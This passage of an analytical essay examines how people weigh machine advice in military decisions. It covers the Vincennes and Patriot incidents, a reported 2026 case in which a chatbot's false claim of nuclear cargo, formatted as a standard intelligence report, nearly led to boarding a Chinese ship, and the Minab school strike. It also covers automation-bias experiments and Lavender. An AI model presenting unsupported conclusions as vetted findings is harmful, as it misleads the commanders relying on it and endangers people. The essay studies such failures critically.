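The most useful evidence on the Vincennes was already on the consoles. An operator can easily confuse one altitude reading with another number, but is unlikely to mistake a series that rises from 6,000 to 12,000 feet for a dive. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending". The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could have seen the decisive change in its flight path only by waiting, because the change had not yet happened when they fired.

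Both crews also needed to know who else was flying. The Vincennes had a timetable and a map of the air routes, although the map made a normal flight look off course. The Patriot crew had much less information, and no direct link over which anyone could tell them that a friendly aircraft was approaching. The Tornado was following the published procedures for returning to base, but those procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

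Authority to wait would have mattered more to the Patriot crew than to Rogers. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they were trained to do so early. Rogers could wait, and he held fire while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to 10. That gave him roughly a minute and a half, but he was busy with the gunboats and his staff kept giving him false reports. Waiting was also risky for both crews. If the Patriot crew's target had been an anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed their radar, and Rogers believed that a fighter could soon attack his ship.

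A rule to trust the system might have saved Flight 655, if it meant trusting the main computers and ignoring both the faulty code and the typed "F-14" label. But the Army had taught that same rule to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A rule to trust human judgment would have helped that crew only if they had known something the computer did not. They had no link to headquarters, so they would have been overruling it on a hunch, and a habit of doing so would also have let real ballistic missiles through. Rogers needed someone to read him the altitude from a console, and the Patriot crew needed a call to headquarters or a little more time.

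## Two intelligence failures in the Iran war of 2026

On the Vincennes, a crew member's guess that the aircraft was an F-14 appeared on the large screens as if the computer had made it. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, commanders received a chatbot's guess about a Chinese ship in what looked like an ordinary analyst's report, and they prepared to board the ship. On the first day of the same war, American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab that the target database still listed as a military site. Both 2026 cases involved AI in today's sense, but AI produced the false statement only in the case of the ship.

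### How a cargo list became a nuclear alarm

Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the ship incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The steps below follow two retellings, Schuler's (2026) *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters of American special forces, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, which is its list of cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
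2. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship, which was in the Middle East. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board.
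5. Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

All of this rests on people who would not give their names, and some claims have more support than others.

| Claim or question | Support |
|---|---|
| The report led the military to prepare an interception | Four anonymous people |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of them |
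| The incident "almost started a war" | One anonymous person |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in American intelligence | One anonymous person |
| What was the ship carrying? | CNN could not find out |
| Was the chatbot a commercial or a government product? | CNN could not find out |
| What checks did the report pass before it circulated? | Unknown |
| Did the analyst know that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong? | Unknown |

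The last two gaps come from TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and the retellings all rely on CNN, so they don't independently confirm the story. Three Democratic senators mentioned the incident in a letter to the Pentagon, but they cited the public report. The preparations are reasonably well supported, but the claim about a war is one person's opinion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* more cautiously predicted a serious diplomatic incident if the boarding had gone ahead. Even so, the boarding would have been a confrontation between two nuclear powers over cargo that a chatbot had misidentified.

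The retellings differ on who put the evidence together. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot combined public information with secret government material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed both kinds of material into it. If the first version is right, the analyst may never have seen the evidence behind the answer, and the chatbot was probably a government system, since a public one should have no access to secret files. If the second is right, the analyst had the evidence and could have compared it with the answer.

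None of these accounts explains why officials took a closer look. If a routine check before any boarding caught the error, the safeguards worked, though very late. If officials caught it only because one officer happened to be curious, the next false report might get through.

### What the standard format hid

A statement's provenance is the record of where it came from, how old its data are and what people or software have done to the data since. The analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but the commanders apparently did not, because the report looked like any other. Officials learned of the AI's role only when they examined the report more closely.

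Someone who reads an answer in a chatbot's window can see that a machine wrote it, and can ask what it is based on. The standard report format suggests that a trained analyst has read the sources and stands behind the conclusion. Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how much that can matter:

- The prior odds that the ship is carrying parts for nuclear weapons are 1 to 500.
- A report by an analyst who has read the sources has a likelihood ratio of 500. The odds become 500 to 500, a probability of 50%.
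- An unchecked answer from a chatbot has a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds become 10 to 500, a probability of 2%.

A commander who reads the chatbot's answer in the standard format will use the first ratio when the second is correct. Preparing to board may be sensible at 50%, but at 2% the commander should have someone read the manifest instead.

The formatting is not evidence for or against a finding (its likelihood ratio is 1), because AI can format a false finding as easily as a true one. A well-written report used to be weak evidence of care, since somebody had to spend hours writing it and might notice a gap in the argument along the way. AI removes most of that work, so the writer has fewer chances to notice a gap.

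The political context may also have made the report more believable. The United States was at war with Iran partly over Iran's nuclear programme, so a shipment of nuclear parts to the region would have fitted what officers expected. As on the Vincennes, the context justified a higher prior but not misreading the evidence.

CNN's sources described conditions that make such errors more likely. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was pushing analysts to produce reports faster. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several also thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. This is only their impression, and the published accounts do not give the age or experience of the analyst in this case.

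### What Directive 203 asks of a report

The United States already had rules that could have exposed the error. They are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The standards go back to a law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law also drew on the inquiry into intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (Belfer Center, 2024).

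The directive contains nine standards for analytical work. Four of them bear directly on the ship.

| Standard | What the report would have needed to contain | Would it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources and methods, and how good they are | That a chatbot drew the conclusion, and from which documents | Very probably, if a reader opened the documents |
| Express and explain uncertainty | How likely it was that the cargo was nuclear, and the reasons for doubt | Perhaps |
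| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | What the manifest called the cargo, apart from the claim about its purpose | Probably |
| Consider alternatives | Other explanations for the same cargo, such as a civilian use | Perhaps |

The third standard would have split the finding into two sentences, one giving the manifest's description of the cargo and the other giving the analyst's judgement that such goods were for nuclear weapons. A reader of only the combined statement, "the ship is carrying nuclear components", could not tell whether anyone had seen those words in a document. The judgement might also have rested on an unstated assumption. Some pumps and high-strength steels, for example, have both civilian and nuclear uses, so a manifest that lists them proves little without evidence about the buyer.

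The standard on alternatives is meant especially for unlikely events with serious consequences, such as a Chinese ship carrying nuclear parts. The directive's fixed scale for uncertainty defines "likely" as 55–80% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. The directive also forbids analysts from stating a likelihood and their confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

However, a chatbot can write a paragraph on uncertainty and a list of alternatives as fluently as it writes a false conclusion. A report could therefore appear to meet all four standards even if nobody had thought about any of them. The sourcing requirement is harder to fake because it refers to material outside the report. ODNI's companion Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires numbered notes for the sources that a report cites directly. A chatbot can invent a note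 too, but a reader can expose it by looking for the document.

Published accounts do not establish whether these rules applied to this report. Directive 203 covers the agencies that American law counts as the intelligence community, along with any others that officials designate. It also lets analysts adapt the standards to the time available. Its periodic reviews of finished reports may improve later work, but they would not stop a boarding that is about to begin.

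### Newer rules for AI-assisted reports

Directive 203 does not mention AI. Some newer rules do:

- A standard on citing open sources, ICS 206-01, gained its first requirements for citing AI in December 2024, according to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a software vendor's guide, quotes an example that names the AI tool and gives the full prompt.
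- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around reports that no person has touched, as Freedberg (2025) reports.
- ODNI's *ICD 505*, a general directive on AI signed in January 2025, has a chief AI officer in each agency oversee its work on AI.

Perhaps neither of the first two would have covered the report on the ship. The citation standard is for public and commercial information, but the chatbot's answer also drew on secret intercepts. A label for reports that no person has touched would not fit one that an analyst had commissioned, formatted and sent. Reports produced partly by a person and partly by AI are probably the most common kind, and the kind in which a reader most needs to know who did what.

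Even quoting the prompt exactly would not have been enough to check the answer, because the same chatbot may answer the same prompt differently the next day, and the prompt does not show which documents the answer came from. But a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given the commanders a reason to question the identification.

Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. In their letter, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate both the ship and the school. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era policy on AI in national security. The senators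 wanted standards that ensure no circulated report contains an AI-generated error. No process achieves that, with or without AI, so a more realistic aim is to let readers see which statements came from AI and trace them to their sources.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, though some reports put the total at nearly 200. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

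The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and the two had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main database that supplies targets. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, later reviews of the building did not update that database either. In 2026 it still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

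The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018. Either the staff's image was older than reported or not detailed enough to show the school, or it did show the school and nobody recognised it. A newer image would fix the first problem, but not necessarily a failure to recognise the school.

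Staff cuts removed another chance to catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. Reviewers map the civilians around a target, which involves finding out who uses a building rather than starting from its label. Officials could not establish whether a review would have raised doubts.

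Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a Russian-language news agency summary, cites CNN for the claim that American commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If so, better links between databases would not have been enough, because the commanders already had the information they needed.

The public has few official findings to compare with these accounts. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN body behind the report. President Trump's administration had at first blamed Iran, although weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which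 Iran does not have. The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March and, according to officials, had nearly finished it months before the autumn. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers wanted to wait until after the elections, while both houses of Congress were drafting provisions to force its release. By early December there was no sign that the report had been published.

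### Maven's part in the strike

Palantir's Maven system combines more than 150 data inputs. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, staff entered the school, already misclassified, along with other possible targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the work of preparing a target list, which used to take hours. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

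No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or invented the classification. The senators fairly described Minab as a case of an AI platform using outdated data, but they also wrote of "spurious outputs". The output was probably an accurate copy of a false entry. The public record does not show how far Maven's software, rather than its users, moved the school up the list.

The officials' main criticism concerns what people expected of the software. Some staff at Central Command thought Maven would flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the investigators could not explain why they thought so. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company has an obvious interest in that answer, just as military officials have an interest in sharing the blame with a contractor. But the two statements are compatible, and they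 show a dangerous gap between what staff expected and what Palantir considered its responsibility. The staff treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, which is an error of omission caused by automation bias. If Maven had no function for finding stale data, it would have given no warning for good and bad targets alike, so the lack of a warning had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence that the data were sound.

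Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argued in March that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. People had overlooked changes in the imagery and missed public information, and an internet search or a closer look at the images could have prevented the strike. The claim about AI is plausible for a system with access to the internet and recent images, but a system that reads only the target database would have repeated the mistake.

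Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One anonymous person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many errors they find or miss. Their benefit also depends on whether people keep checking. Take a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, where staff find 60% of the errors and the functions independently find half. Staff alone would miss 20 errors, and staff and the functions together would miss about 10. If staff stopped checking, the functions alone would miss about 25, more than staff missed without them.

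| Who checks | Wrong targets that remain |
|---|---|
| Staff only | 20 |
| Staff and software | 10 |
| Software only, because staff now rely on it | 25 |

In the last case the software works exactly as intended, and more wrong targets get through than before Palantir added it.

### A question for each fault

The chatbot's conclusion about a current shipment was false. The label in Minab had once been true, but nobody had updated it. An officer needs to ask a different question to catch each kind of error.

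The question to ask about the ship is "Which document shows this, and who has read it?" To answer it, the analyst would have had to produce the manifest or an intercept and point to the words about nuclear components. If the chatbot had made those words up, the analyst would have had nothing to point to. If it had misread a real entry, someone who knew about such cargo could have noticed the mistake.

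For the school, the question is **"What is the date of the newest evidence that this is still a military building?"** The answer should be the date of an image or report that somebody examined to check whether the building was still military. The date of the last review is not enough, because reviewers had looked at the site without updating the database.

An officer who asked each question about the other case would probably have missed the fault. He might have received a genuine record of a military compound if he asked for the document behind the Minab target, and he would have heard that the data on the ship were recent if he asked how old they were.

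*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that inquiries after the strike centred on whether a human had verified the target. That question is too vague, because someone who had only compared the target with the database could truthfully have answered yes.

The age of an entry matters because errors accumulate. Suppose 1% of military sites change their use each year. Of 1,000 entries checked against fresh images last month, about one will be wrong, compared with about 86 of 1,000 entries last checked nine years ago. If the screen shows only the label "Revolutionary Guard facility", the officer cannot tell when the entry was last checked. Adding data inputs will not help if they all copy the label from the same database.

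Lack of time is a weaker excuse than it may seem. Semafor cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included the school. At five minutes per site, searching public sources for 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for ten people. Five minutes may be too little for a site with an uncertain name in a foreign language, and some military sites do not appear in public sources. But staff could have started with the oldest entries and those closest to homes and schools. They could also have taken a target off the first day's list if nobody knew how old the evidence for it was, since a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for a decade can usually wait another day.

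## Experiments on AI advice about targets

The Iran war cases became public because something had gone wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often people trust AI advice too much or too little. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving soldiers and civilians AI advice about targets, some of it deliberately wrong. The results appear to conflict. Some participants followed wrong advice, some were less willing to accept a strike recommendation from a machine than from a person, and one group hardly seemed to react to the AI.

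### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

The largest of these experiments took place in 2022. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to go by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail, and practised on five pictures with no time limit. Ten test rounds followed:

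1. The participant had 10 seconds, or 7 in the harder rounds, to call a partly hidden aircraft friendly or enemy.
2. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave a recommendation. The text presented this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.
3. The participant kept the first answer or switched.

The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time. With only two possible answers, the advice was worthless as evidence, because an "enemy" verdict was as likely for a friendly aircraft as for an enemy one (a likelihood ratio of 1). Participants could not know this, and someone who read that an algorithm had been extensively tested had a fair reason to listen to it.

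Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they switched on AI advice depended on their background in AI. The survey measured this background with quiz questions and questions about programming experience, the AI products participants used and what they had heard about AI. The estimated chance of switching on AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, a little knowledge makes them rely on it too much, and more knowledge corrects this.

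The rise and fall in switching is statistically solid, but switching is not the same as over-reliance. A person who switches after correct advice has done well, and a low rate of switching could mean good judgement or stubbornness. One of the paper's supplementary results is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of creating one, rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%. This supports the idea that knowledge helps, but few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

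Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points overall. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI and people who were good at the task. Those with a perfect practice score switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. Those who had got every practice round wrong most needed to know how good the AI was, but they switched more than 25% of the time however the text described it.

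### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had volunteered from a compulsory course of 529 students. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

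| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch on right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's estimate of how often wrong AI advice misled people | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and the 8.3% describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9% is 20 out of the 516 rounds in the table, which include both right and wrong advice. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each should have had about 524 rounds with advice, which is close to 516. Only about half of those rounds had wrong advice, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8%. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18%. The model's estimates, 8.3% and 18.2%, are close to these figures and also adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are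 the better measures of how often wrong advice misleads people.

The 45% figure needs more caution. If the advice was right in half of the rounds, or about 258, the cadets "did not switch" in 229 of those, or 89%. It is hard to believe that they rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which a participant's first answer was already right. According to the paper, the count covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals look too large for that.

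A rough correction for advice that participants already agreed with changes the comparison between the groups. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. If they did as well in the test, they already agreed with about 199 of the 258 correct recommendations and rejected about 30 of the other 59, or half. The civilians got 52% right in practice, and by the same calculation they rejected about 80% of the correct recommendations that contradicted them. These estimates are uncertain because practice had no time limit. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 60% under time pressure, their rejection rate would be 72%. Still, the finding that both groups were equally averse to correct advice has weak support, and the cadets may have been better at accepting it too.

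The cadets' advantage when the advice was wrong is better established, but its cause is unclear. The civilians' practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing, so many of them had no sound basis for rejecting a wrong recommendation. But the gap persisted when the statistical model controlled for practice scores, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The cadets also knew much more about AI and were far less likely to think it more accurate than people. However, AI background did not predict errors in the model, which weakens the theory that education about AI made the difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped but acknowledge that they have not shown this. Other differences between the groups may also have mattered, since the civilians came from nine countries, included more women, and took the test three years earlier, before chatbots were widely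 used.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human. The young civilians hardly reacted to either description. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is honest, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment because the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others.

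The design could also detect only errors of commission. It did not test whether participants would miss an enemy aircraft when the AI raised no alarm.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) studied a task closer to approving a real air strike than identifying an aircraft in a picture. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants used intelligence from either the AI system or human intelligence officers to decide whether to approve strikes. The scenarios differed in how much harm to civilians they involved. In the second experiment, participants also saw some of the source data behind a recommendation.

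Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than AI, especially when many civilians were at risk. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" and adds that explanations reduced it. Shereshevsky goes further in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap. Neither account gives the size of the gap in approval rates, and a gap of two percentage points would affect a bombing campaign far less than a gap of thirty.

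A preference for human sources is aversion only if the AI is accurate enough to deserve more trust than it gets. If the officers' intelligence was more reliable, the participants were right to prefer it. The finding of no automation bias means only that participants did not defer to the AI more than to human officers. They may have deferred too much to both. Suppose that half of each source's recommendations are sound, and that personnel approve 80% of the officers' recommendations and 70% of the AI's. They prefer the human source, but they still approve at least 20 unsound recommendations out of every 100 from the AI.

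According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, which cites the study's tables, participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. If the comment is right, the approvals partly reflected factors unrelated to whether the intelligence was correct.

### Conflicting accounts of Lavender

The Israeli result surprised many people because of Lavender, an AI system that Israel's military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an account of it based on six intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had first-hand involvement. According to a summary in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to examine the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence. One officer said that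 people acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. They did this even though they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* recounts that The Guardian put the number of potential targets at 37,000.

The military replied that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). A legal article in *JUSTICE* explains that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. These statements do not contradict the officers' account, because a person who approves a target after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. The dispute is about how much people checked targets before approving them.

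Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that decisions were made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that Israel's commanders required. That would shift responsibility from the operators to the commanders, but it would not by itself show that anyone checked the targets carefully.

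If the officers' account is right, the check was nearly useless. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it should not have been there, and every man among them would have passed the check.

The account of Lavender and the Israeli experiments could both be accurate. Participants in the experiments had no commander who had already approved the system's lists, and they knew that researchers were studying their choices. In Gaza, an officer who doubted Lavender may have approved the target anyway because that was the policy. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the senior officers who set those procedures, not with the operator's psychology.

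Officers' reluctance to approve individual AI-recommended targets also does little to limit the total number of strikes. In Shereshevsky's example, a human process finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. If officers approved 90% of the human process's targets and only 60% of the AI's, they would approve 90 strikes a year from the human process and 10,950 from the AI.

### Senior officers and trainee gunners

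Two further studies come from the American and Australian armed forces. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most aged between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in each (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). A computer assembled the descriptions at random from nine features. The table shows the average effect of some features on trust, on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

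| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Most instead of fewest civilian deaths | −0.31 |

Civilian deaths affected the ratings almost three times as much as precision did. A commander could use a perfectly reliable system in a strike that kills hundreds of civilians, so the officers' ratings probably reflected their approval of the operation as well as their judgement of the system's reliability.

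The same may be true of the Israeli personnel, but moral reluctance alone would have lowered their approval of human and AI recommendations alike. The gap in approval widened as civilian harm grew, so perhaps they also wanted a person to be accountable for the decision. One of Lushenko's officers wanted precision above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

Lushenko measured what officers said about a technology in general and did not give them any advice to accept or reject. Although the paper is about strategic decisions, its scenario concerned Army forces in battle.

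The Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, recorded the actions of 81 trainee officers. In 2024, the trainees played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon and each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, an unknown person holding a gun, a camera or a phone came near friendly soldiers, and the trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

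The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. In a longer paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues suggest that this holds for straightforward situations where people are confident in what they see.

The trainees made many mistakes, however confident they were. In one set of clips, the published estimates imply that they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera (assuming the researchers used a standard logit model, as is usual for such data). Correct labels could therefore have improved their decisions considerably. The trainees had read beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore correct ones too. With only 81 participants, the study could also have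 missed a modest effect.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The Israeli experiments compared AI advice with human advice, the Australian one compared it with no advice, and the West Point analysis compared correct AI advice with incorrect AI advice. The same person could easily show "aversion" in the first comparison, no reaction in the second and automation bias in the third.

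How much people rely on advice also depends on the task. The Australian trainees could look at the object in the person's hands and relied on what they saw. In the hardest aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, and participants switched more often. An officer who approves a strike usually sees the evidence only through the system or the analyst who presents it, so the reputation of the source counts for more.

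People seem to grow more cautious about algorithms as stakes rise but rely on them more when short of time, according to earlier research that Horowitz and Kahn draw on. A crisis brings high stakes and time pressure together. None of these experiments involved real stakes or approving targets for a whole shift, as tired staff do in a real campaign.

Small changes of wording can reverse a preference. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers most often for a human analyst when both kinds of adviser were described as extensively tested, and more often for the AI when both were described as still in testing. They may have thought that a partly trained machine was still better than a partly trained person. No single one of these studies therefore shows that soldiers generally trust AI too much or too little.

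### How a more accurate system can make its users worse

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

A likely reason is that checking a system that is nearly always right almost never turns anything up, so people stop doing it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 recommendations:

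- One system is wrong 100 times. Its users are wary and catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through.
- Another is wrong only 20 times. Its users have stopped checking, so 20 get through.

The second system makes a fifth as many errors as the first, but its users act on the same number. If it made only 5 errors, its users would act on fewer than the first system's users do, even if they checked nothing. An accurate system is therefore still worth having, but the number of errors that reach a commander also depends on how many its users catch.

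The figure also has to come from conditions like those in which the system will be used. Suppose the second system is right on every routine day and makes all 20 of its errors in the first hours of a crisis, when the data are unlike any it has handled before. By then, months of correct advice could have convinced its users that checking was a waste of time.

The experiments on targets could not have detected this habit, because each participant saw only about a dozen cases. It may have developed among the operators of Lavender. A passage of the Israeli study, which another reader quotes under Schneier's post, mentions reports that operators came to trust the system so much that many barely paused before approving a target.

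### Does an explanation improve judgement?

The Israeli researchers found that explanations made people more willing to approve the AI's recommendations, and they write in their abstract that explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Whether explanations led to better decisions depends on which recommendations people became more willing to approve.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 unsound. Officers approve 60% of each kind when the system gives no explanations. The designers then add explanations.

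| | Sound targets approved | Unsound targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation that reassures | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 3 | 75 |

Both explanations raise the approval rate from 60% to 75%. The reassuring one makes officers approve everything more readily, so three more unsound strikes go ahead. The other helps them see which recommendations are wrong. A study that records only the approval rate cannot distinguish between the two. Researchers would have to include recommendations they know to be right or wrong, as the aircraft experiment did, and count how often officers approve the wrong ones and reject the right ones.

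Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of this problem by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs got users to verify the output independently. It also found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

An accurate explanation can also mislead. If the software behind the Minab strike had shown the target database entry as the basis for its recommendation, an officer would have seen a real but outdated record.

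## Simulated nuclear crises with AI

The experiments on targets tested whether people would accept a machine's assessment of an aircraft or a proposed air strike. In a nuclear crisis, the advice might be to attack before the enemy does. There are no known real cases of people receiving such advice from AI, so researchers have simulated them. Some simulations gave people an adviser that was wrong. Others had AI models play the national leaders. These received more press coverage, but playing a leader is a different task from advising one.

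### A false warning from a trusted adviser

Tao Burga, in *AI-nuclear integration*, describes an undergraduate thesis experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's:

1. Each participant went through five crises between the United States and North Korea, with a minute and three quarters for each. Every crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators.
2. One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from an AI model trained on military data. Burga had manipulated these assessments.
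3. Participants estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.
4. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked mild, but the AI gave a 67% chance of attack and advised a preemptive strike.

One of the groups with AI had received reliable assessments in all four earlier crises, while the other had once received a clearly unreasonable risk assessment in a calm situation.

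| Group | Struck first in the final crisis | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

People whose AI had always been right were more than three times as likely to strike as people without AI. The difference is statistically significant, but only 11 people struck in the first group and 3 in the second, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages and the total of 113, which fit no other group sizes.

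The AI's assessment used the same 25 indicators that the participants could read, so it was a second opinion on that evidence rather than independent confirmation. Its record was also short, and an adviser that is wrong one time in five still has a 41% chance of getting four answers in a row right (0.8⁴).

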